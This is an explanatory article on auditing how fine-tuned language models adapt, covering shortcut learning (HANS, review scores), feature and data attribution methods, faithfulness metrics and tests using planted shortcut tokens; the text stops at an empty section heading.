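# Using post-hoc explanations to audit how language models adapt to new data

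## What an audit of adaptation asks

A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of general text before it is given any particular task. Adaptation is any further step that fits the model to new data or a new task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. An audit of adaptation checks what the model learned in that step. It mainly uses post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model.

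An adapted model needs auditing because it can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Mosbach, in *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, treats this as well established, and also points to a large body of evidence that pre-trained models encode much grammatical and factual knowledge. So a model may already have the knowledge a task requires, yet rely on something cruder after adaptation.

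### Ways to adapt a model

Most adaptation is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on examples of the new task. For a task with a fixed set of labels, developers usually add a classification head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into one score per label. The head starts from random values, and full fine-tuning adjusts it along with all the model's existing weights. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) count 2,048 new parameters for a two-label task on RoBERTa-large, a widely used pre-trained model, and point out that this is a lot to learn from 32 labelled examples.

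Prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling a blank, so it trains only existing weights and needs no new layer. After the review "No reason to watch it." the developer adds "It was" and a blank. The model's probability for "great" in the blank counts towards a positive label, and for "terrible" towards a negative one. With 16 examples per label, Gao and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy this way on short film-review sentences, against 81.4% with a new layer. Because the model can attempt the task before any fine-tuning, an auditor can also compare its behaviour before and after, which a new layer with random weights doesn't allow.

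Models that generate text go through instruction tuning. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a base model has seen few examples of instructions and responses, so developers train it on prompts paired with good responses. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards responses people prefer. The resulting assistant produces open text, so there is no short list of labels to explain.

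### What a test score leaves open

Developers normally judge an adapted model on examples held back from the same collection that supplied the training data. This in-domain test measures how often the model is right on data of that kind, but it shows little about whether the model has learned the intended task or some other rule. An unintended rule that fits most of the training examples will also fit most of the held-back ones, because the same people gathered both in the same way. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) notes that errors in data collection reach the test data too, so even a proper split yields good scores.

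Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a RoBERTa-large classifier on IMDB film reviews and got 95.9% test accuracy. They then searched for small edits that would flip its predictions. One review praised the cast's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". Changing the score to "4/10" flipped the prediction from positive to negative, even though all the praise remained. Across 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review's words, the search removed written scores, among other items, far more often than their frequency would predict. The study does not measure how many reviews the model judges by the score alone. Test accuracy could hardly have revealed a reliance on scores, because someone who writes "7/10" has usually written a favourable review.

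The other standard case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if it does, and "contradiction" or "neutral" if it does not. A model can score well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the training set of MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection, for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule.

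McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models had adopted the overlap rule. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and in every pair the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In half of the pairs, the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". In the other half it does not, as when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that follows the overlap rule will get the first half right and the second half wrong.

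BERT, then a leading pre-trained model, scored 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On HANS, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 95 to 99% on the pairs where "entailment" is correct and 4 to 16% on the rest, depending on the type of overlap. Difficulty alone does not explain this gap, since crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%). When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT got nearly everything right. It may have partly memorised the templates, but the result suggests that its earlier failures were due more to the MNLI training data than to a limit on what BERT could learn.

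HANS is an out-of-domain test whose examples deliberately differ from the training data. Newer models do better on it, though unevenly. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and measured scores of about 52% and 74%, respectively, on HANS as a whole. Larger models and longer training also improve lexical generalization (*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, 2022).

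The problem with in-domain scores persists with current large language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test sentences. Systems that answer without first reasoning step by step kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a collection whose writers tried to fool strong models. Yet all eight language models scored between 93 and 98% on 148 new, intact pairs written to avoid the best-known cues. The models can evidently draw the inferences, but we can't tell from MNLI scores whether they did, because a model can get the same score by reading the cues as by understanding the sentences.

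Cues can also distort comparisons between models. On the deductive-reasoning benchmark in *JustLogic* (2025), a rule based only on word overlap scores 71.8%. On items where overlap doesn't help, GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

HANS is also limited, because somebody had to suspect the overlap rule before building a test for it. Explanations are attractive because they might reveal rules that nobody thought of.

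### Patterns in the data, rules in the model

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a feature and a label, where the link is not part of the intended task. Anyone can find one by counting, without a model. A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that works on the training distribution but fails when the data shift slightly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, stating that a correlation gives rise to a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

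A strong correlation between a feature and a label gives auditors a reason to examine a model, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. Auditors who skip this distinction will conclude that models rely on features they don't use. In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this figure alone doesn't show whether BERT relies on the word. They took ten features that correlate with a label in MNLI, edited each out of sample inputs, and checked how the predictions changed. After training on the same data, BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was about 10.

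### What a post-hoc explanation offers

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by what they assign scores to. Feature attribution scores each input token (a word or piece of a word) by its contribution to a prediction. Data attribution scores training examples by their influence on the prediction. Component attribution scores the model's internal parts, from single neurons to whole layers.

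Which kind of explanation is useful depends on the fault. If a model relies on written ratings, "7/10" should be near the top of the token scores. Reliance on word overlap is harder to detect this way, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and no single token carries it. Partly for this reason, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) study only shortcuts made of particular tokens in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

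An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose an explanation of the IMDB classifier highlighted "outstanding" and "impressed". Most readers would find it plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had relied on the "7/10" instead.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation may not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users decide which answers to trust, but users would learn nothing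 about how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than require complete faithfulness. There is still no settled way to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

If an explanation highlights a comma, the explanation may be bad, or it may accurately describe a bad model. An auditor cannot tell which by judging how plausible the explanation looks, so they need an independent check on the explanation method.

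### The auditor's questions

An audit has to answer three questions about an adapted model:

- What does the model rely on?
- Did adaptation cause it to?
- Is what it relies on part of the intended task?

Explanations offer hypotheses about what a model relies on, and these can be true or false. To attribute that reliance to adaptation, the auditor also needs to compare the adapted model with the model before adaptation. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for RoBERTa-large, using 512 MNLI examples per label.

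| State of the model | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the blank, no fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| After prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| After fine-tuning with a classification head | 81.4 | 52.6 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the in-domain test and worse at HANS. The model started at only 62.6% on HANS, where guessing yields 50%, and some of the drop may simply reflect the model answering "entailment" more often. But the details fit a learned shortcut. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule works and fell on those where it fails. When Utama and colleagues penalised the model for moving far from its pre-trained weights, HANS accuracy recovered to 60.2%, while MNLI accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Adaptation seems to have damaged something that the pre-trained model had.

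People must decide whether a rule belongs to the task. A written score is the reviewer's own verdict, so reading it is a sensible way to sort reviews if they will only ever come from a site where everybody gives a score. The same habit is a fault if the model must also handle reviews that have no score or that quote another critic's. Examining the model can't establish which of these uses the developers intended. Jacovi and Goldberg keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness because it brings in ideas about what the model should do. An auditor of adaptation needs those ideas, and it is safer to write them down before looking at any explanations.

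The work then follows a fairly fixed order. The auditor chooses an explanation method that could reveal the kind of fault in question and tests it on a model with a planted shortcut, which is added to the training data so that the correct explanation is known in advance. If the method reveals the shortcut, the auditor applies it to the adapted model and compares the output with the word statistics of the training data. Explanations from earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help show when any change occurred. The result is a list of suspected faults that includes some false alarms and may miss real faults. To check a suspected fault, the auditor removes the relevant feature from the input without changing the correct label and sees whether the prediction changes. If the model writes free text, the auditor must first decide which part of the output to explain.

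## Choosing and computing an explanation

Feature attribution methods can disagree sharply about a single prediction. Bastings and colleagues show this with a BERT classifier and one sentence from a film review. One common method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier links certain names with a label could not tell from these scores whether it does.

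The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as what an input would look like without a given word. They want anyone who reports scores to report these assumptions as well. An auditor therefore needs to know what each method computes before choosing one.

### Scores from gradients

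A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when those numbers change slightly. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let f(x) be the model's score for the label the auditor wants to explain. The gradient for token i, ∇ᵢf(x), contains as many numbers as the embedding, so the auditor has to reduce it to a single score for the token.

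The gradient norm is the length of this list of numbers:

score(i) = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

The usual choice is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). Neither can be negative, so the score shows how sensitive the prediction is to a token, but not whether the token counts for or against the label.

Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

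score(i) = xᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x)

If the model were linear, these scores would add up exactly to the difference between its output for the text and its output for an all-zero input. For a language model, they are only a rough estimate. Both methods need very little compute, just one forward pass for the prediction and one backward pass for the gradients. The auditor needs access to the model's weights and must decide whether f is the label's probability or the raw score from which the model calculates it.

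Both methods measure only the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, so they can miss an important feature. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, so the feature accounts for the whole prediction. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034, so both methods would rate the feature as nearly irrelevant. A text classifier can behave the same way when it is so confident that small changes barely move its output.

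Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts at a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input in m steps:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

In the one-feature example with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.993, as it should be. With enough steps, the scores for all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), so an auditor can check whether m was large enough. Each step takes a forward and backward pass. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 steps as typical, while Bastings and colleagues tried 100 and 1,000.

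The baseline is a harder choice. For text, it can be a zero vector, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token that stands for padding, a hidden word or an unknown word. The result can depend heavily on this choice. For example, suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and both are 1 in the input being explained. If the baseline sets both features to 0, each gets a score of ½. If the baseline is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second feature gets all the credit, because only that feature changed. Both results are correct for their baselines. Zhao and colleagues note that no clear criterion exists for choosing a baseline, and that a straight line between embeddings is a poor fit for language, which consists of separate words. It is sensible to fix the baseline before looking at any results and then repeat the analysis with a second one.

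### Scores from altered inputs

Other methods remove words from the input and record how the prediction changes. They need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a model that the auditor can query but not inspect.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this many times for one input and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each altered version has a list z, in which zᵢ is 1 if token i is still there and 0 if it is gone. LIME then finds the weights w that minimise

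Σ π(z) · [f(x with only the tokens in z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

where the outer sum runs over all the altered versions. The factor π(z) gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original, and the original method adds a penalty that favours simple models with few non-zero weights. The weight wᵢ is the score for token i. Bastings and colleagues used 100, 1,000 or 3,000 altered versions per input, each of which costs one forward pass. They also compared three ways of removing a token: erasing it, replacing it with the token for unknown words, and replacing it with the mask token, which marks hidden words in BERT's pre-training.

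Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are tokens, and v(S) is the model's score when only the tokens in the set S are present. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that token joins the others, taken over every order in which the tokens could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

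The sum covers every set S of tokens that leaves out token i, and d is the total number of tokens. The factorials give the share of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Suppose a classifier reads the phrase "not bad". Its score for "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.1 with "bad" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.7 with both. Two words can arrive in only two orders:

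| Order of arrival | Change from adding "bad" | Change from adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "bad", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 |
| "not", then "bad" | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Shapley value (average) | −0.05 | +0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the scores for the full phrase and for no words. Each word alone lowers the score, and only the combination raises it. The effect of the combination is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = +0.7, and the Shapley formula splits this equally between the two words. An auditor looking only at the two values would wrongly conclude that "not" is a positive word and that "bad" hardly matters.

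Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, that also scores groups of words. For "not bad" it gives −0.4 to "bad", −0.1 to "not" and +0.7 to the pair, which describes the phrase much better. The drawback is the number of groups to score, since a 268-word text, the average length of an IMDB review, contains 35,778 pairs.

Even ordinary Shapley values take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of a text's d tokens, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 tokens. Auditors therefore sample random token orders and average the results. The estimate is right on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows, but one order for a 268-word review already takes about 268 forward passes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used sampled Shapley values to study BERT and RoBERTa in *Pathologies of Pre-trained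 Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, limiting the study to 1,000 test examples per dataset because of the computation required.

The auditor must also decide what replaces an absent word. A fixed filler token is simple but produces text that nobody would write. Using words that are likely in the context keeps the text natural, but they may mean the same thing as the original word, in which case the change in the prediction understates that word's role. The two approaches give the same Shapley values only if the words are independent of one another, and words in real sentences are not.

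### Attention weights

Language models such as BERT consist of layers, and in each layer every token position gathers information from the other positions. Attention weights set the proportions. If sⱼ measures how well position j matches what the current position needs, then

weight(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like importance scores. The model already calculates them, so the auditor only has to choose a layer and decide how to combine its attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. Chen and colleagues used the last layer.

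A large attention weight doesn't show that a word mattered. By the last layer, each position already holds a mixture of information from the whole text, so a high weight on the position of "film" may have little to do with that word. Attention rollout follows this mixing by multiplying the weights through all the layers, but it leaves out everything the model does between attention steps. Sarpong and Commey also point to experiments in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction. Attention may suggest what to examine, but an auditor should not rely on it alone.

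### Scoring faithfulness by deleting words

Researchers most often score how faithful an explanation method is by deleting the words that its explanations rank highest. If the model relied on those words, its confidence should fall.

Two standard scores use this idea. Let p(x) be the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text.

- Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top words). A high value is good.
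- Sufficiency = p(x) − p(the top words alone). A low value is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 when "7/10" is removed from the review, and is 0.90 when only "7/10" is kept. An explanation that ranks "7/10" first then has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05, which are both good scores.

AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) repeats the deletion test for different numbers of words. It deletes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to U words:

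AOPC = 1/(U + 1) · Σᵤ [p(x) − p(x without the top u words)], for u = 1, …, U, averaged over all test inputs

Chen and colleagues used AOPC with U = 10 to choose their explanation method. They compared four methods on BERT after fine-tuning it on 1% of the training data (about 200 reviews for IMDB). The fourth method, word masks, learns which words it can hide. The table also includes their results for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

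| Method | AOPC on IMDB | AOPC on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Word masks | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The IMDB score of 0.41 means that the deletions lowered the model's confidence by about 45 percentage points on average, after correcting for the division by 11 rather than 10. For integrated gradients, the drop was about 9 points. Sampled Shapley values also came first on the other four datasets and for RoBERTa. The ranking of the other methods varied more, with word masks second on IMDB and last on SNLI. The comparison doesn't include random word deletion as a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.08 is good.

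Scores of this kind face two serious objections. One is that the deletions produce text unlike the training data. SNLI sentences average 14 words, so an input that has lost ten words may be little more than a fragment. The model's confidence may fall because the text is strange, regardless of how much the missing words mattered to the prediction. Zhao and colleagues also report that models sometimes stay highly confident when deletions have reduced the input to nonsense. In that case, almost any selection of words would get a good sufficiency score.

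The other objection is that the test is partly circular. Sampled Shapley values and AOPC both come from removing words and measuring the change in the output, so the test favors Shapley values. With a related score, infidelity, the choice of test determines which explanation scores best. Infidelity compares the change that an explanation predicts for each alteration of the input with the change that actually occurs. As Sarpong and Commey explain, once an evaluator has chosen which alterations to try, a least-squares formula gives the explanation with the best possible score.

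The Shapley result still has value despite this advantage. Word masks also hide words, yet they scored only 0.09 on IMDB, so methods that work by deletion don't always score well. Sampled Shapley values are also a good choice for an auditor who wants to know how missing words change the model's output. But a high AOPC is weak evidence that a method shows what the model relied on when it processed the intact text. Planted shortcuts offer a more independent test, because there the correct explanation doesn't depend on deletion. Chen and colleagues also left out the gradient norm, so their table can't show whether a method that takes much less computation would have served as well.

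Retraining deals with the strange-text problem. ROAR (remove and retrain) removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. Text with gaps is no longer unlike the model's training data, but each measurement requires a full training run. Retraining also creates a problem for audits, because the new model may rely on different words from the model being audited.

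Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the training instead. They define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions, such as hiding a token. A faithful explanation's scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance ("agreement"), and the model must have been trained on those interventions ("validity"). Deleting tokens to explain a model that had only ordinary training fails the validity condition. Gradients can fail the agreement condition, since the effect of a tiny change to an embedding need not match the effect of removing a word.

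Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text in which some tokens are hidden, so a hidden token is a normal input for it. BERT's pre-training also hides words, but ordinary fine-tuning does not, as Bastings and colleagues point out. Developers could add hidden words to their fine-tuning data, and Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did so. But developers would have to do this before the audit, and it produces a somewhat different model. This change also addresses only the objection about strange text. Agreement still depends on predicting what interventions do, so methods that work by intervention would keep their advantage.

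### Tracing a prediction to training examples

All the methods so far score individual words, so they are poorly suited to word overlap and rules of syntax, which are relations between words. One HANS pair is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that only checks for shared words and a model that compares who visited whom both have to use "doctors", "visited" and "lawyer", so the same highlights would fit either model.

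Influence functions score training examples instead of tokens. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took them from robust statistics and applied them to neural networks. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing, without actually retraining the model. For a training example z and a test input t,

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

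L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training example changes with the weights. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H estimates how far the final weights would move if the example were removed from training. Multiplying by ∇L(t) then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test input. If L(t) is the loss for the label that the model predicted, a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example.

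The theory holds only if the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so researchers adjust H and approximate its inverse. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether the results were still useful for BERT. They reduced the computation by training only the last four of its twelve layers, and used 10,000 training examples. Scoring all of these for one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

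One check was to remove the 10% of training examples with the highest scores for a test input and retrain the model. On inference data, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. On sentiment data, confidence fell by 6.0% when the highest-scoring examples were removed and by 1.7% when random ones were. So the scores did identify examples that affected the prediction, at least when a thousand were removed together.

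Han and colleagues then looked for the overlap rule in a model trained on MNLI. One of their test pairs was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", which the model correctly labelled as entailment. In the most influential training examples, the two sentences of each pair shared many words, as in "Do it now, think 'bout it later" and "Don't think about it now, just do it". These examples were not about managers or secretaries, and few were similar in meaning to the test pair.

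To measure the pattern, the researchers plotted each training example's word overlap against its influence score and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive quadratic coefficient means the curve is U-shaped, so the examples with the strongest influence in either direction have the most overlap. The average coefficient was about 3.3 (in thousandths) for HANS pairs and 0.65 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS pairs labelled as entailment, the overlap coefficient dropped from 3.05 to 0.53 and the negation coefficient rose from −1.13 to 0.27, which suggests that the model was now also responding to negation.

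This shows well that training examples can reveal a fault that highlighted words would not. It is weaker evidence that the model used the overlap rule, because every HANS pair has complete overlap and influence functions may just favour training examples that resemble the test input. The coefficient was almost the same whether the model answered "entailment" (3.28) or "non-entailment" (3.30), although the overlap rule should lead only to "entailment". Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognised the overlap when it gave the other answer. They state that finding a pattern among the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model exploited it.

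*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of resemblance directly by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern. It then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences for test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern with the largest training set. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, whereas a simple word-matching search found them every time. Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Auditors can therefore expect a list of influential examples to mix direct evidence with looser similarities. These experiments concern pre-training, so the figures may not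 carry over to fine-tuning.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible for each answer. TRAK, one of the newer attribution methods, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. This is a problem for audits because a shortcut usually has many supporting examples in the training data.

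In the same study, Yu and colleagues partly fixed this problem by counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document and changing the loss. Only a few tokens in a document carry the relevant evidence, so averaging over the whole document dilutes their signal. The usual loss weakens it further, because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once the model has learned a token well enough that p is 0.99, only a hundredth of the gradient is left. The new loss, based on log-odds, lacks this factor. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

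Influence estimates may be unreliable for large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of deleting or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. An auditor can guard against both problems by using two methods and, where the model is small enough, retraining it without the suspected examples.

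### Matching the method to the fault

The choice of explanation depends on what the auditor can access, how many predictions need explaining and what kind of fault seems likely. Gradients take little enough compute to run on a whole test set, and the auditor can then use more compute-intensive methods on a smaller sample. If the suspected fault is a relation between words, looking at training examples makes more sense than computing word scores more precisely.

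| Method | Access needed | Cost per prediction | Faults it can display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Single words, short phrases |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Single words, including some that plain gradients miss |
| Attention weights | Internal values | One forward pass | Hints only |
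| LIME | Outputs | About 100 to 3,000 forward passes | Single words |
| Sampled Shapley values | Outputs | About one forward pass per word for each sampled order | Single words; combinations if the auditor adds interaction scores |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | About ten minutes for 10,000 examples on BERT in 2020 | Patterns shared by training examples, such as word overlap |

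## Testing the explanation method on a planted shortcut

An explanation method suited to finding single words may still rank the wrong words first in a particular model. To check, an auditor can train a model with a planted shortcut and see whether the method ranks the planted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues proposed a procedure for this test in 2021 and used it to compare four kinds of feature attribution.

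### The six steps

1. Choose a type of shortcut and a way to write it into a text.
2. Add examples with the shortcut to a real dataset, and build a separate test set in which every example has it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of each synthetic test example with every explanation method.
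6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

The study used three types of shortcut, all made of special tokens (written here as #0 and #1) that never occur in the original data.

- **Single token:** a text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the label is 0 if #0 comes first and 1 if #1 comes first.

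Real shortcuts often need several tokens too. In a film review, "7" means little unless "/10" follows it.

To make a synthetic example, the researchers copied a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the shortcut alone, so a positive review could be labeled negative. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary examples and kept the original label. Otherwise, a model could have treated every text with a strange token as a special case.

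They did this for three datasets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Pairing each dataset with each of the three shortcuts gave nine settings. In each, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text token by token.

Step 4 establishes what the correct explanation is. On the synthetic test sets, every model trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while the models trained on the original data scored 50%. The 50% shows that the ordinary words in these texts don't predict the label, so a model that scores almost 100% must be using the planted tokens. On ordinary test data, the planted examples lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at that score would hardly have noticed them.

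Two measures then compare the rankings with the planted tokens. If the shortcut has k tokens,

precision = (number of shortcut tokens among the top k) / k, averaged over all test texts

The other measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to reach all the shortcut tokens. Suppose a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other fifteenth. Its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 15, so a developer who reads only the top few words will see only one of the two tokens.

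### Results for BERT and for an older network

The table gives the range of precision over the nine settings, with the average in brackets. A random ranking scores 0.10 at best.

| Method and settings | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 (0.98) | 0.37–1.00 (0.61) |
| Gradient, average of its numbers | 0.38–0.45 (0.42) | 0.20–0.60 (0.35) |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 (0.44) | 0.35–1.00 (0.82) |
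| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.47–0.99 (0.65) | 0.71–1.00 (0.84) |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.14–0.79 (0.36) | 0.67–1.00 (0.82) |
| LIME, 100 altered versions | 0.44–0.91 (0.68) | 0.50–0.98 (0.75) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered versions | 0.59–1.00 (0.83) | 0.66–1.00 (0.85) |

For BERT, the gradient norm was clearly the best method, although it needs very little compute. Its lowest score, 0.87, came from the token-in-context shortcut in long IMDB reviews. Gradient times input uses the same gradients but did far worse, with a mean rank between 17 and 214. The gradient norm's lack of a sign, which sometimes leads developers to reject it, matters little when the aim is to find the shortcut, because the auditor can look up afterwards which label the token goes with.

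The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the single-token shortcut in IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as baseline, 0.59 with a zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token. In SST-2, however, the padding token did best of the three. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Checking that the scores add up to the right total wouldn't have exposed the poor baselines, because with enough steps the scores add up for any baseline.

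LIME's precision depended on how many altered versions of each text it used. On toxic comments with a single-token shortcut, its precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 versions to 0.98 with 1,000, with little further gain at 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word token generally worked better than replacing them with the mask token, perhaps because BERT doesn't see the mask token during fine-tuning.

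The methods ranked differently for the LSTM than for BERT. The gradient norm scored only about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, while gradient times input, one of the worst methods for BERT, found every single-token shortcut. But gradient times input scored only 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, so a perfect result on the simplest type of shortcut doesn't guarantee a good result on another type. The researchers suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but the experiments don't test this.

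These results come from one training run per setting, on English texts with two possible labels. The larger of the two models was BERT, with 109 million parameters. BERT had never seen the invented tokens before fine-tuning, and the complete shortcut always determined the label, so its output may be more sensitive to these tokens than to a real word with many uses. This could make the gradient norm in particular look more effective than it would be for real words, since it measures that sensitivity.

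### When the settings cause the failure

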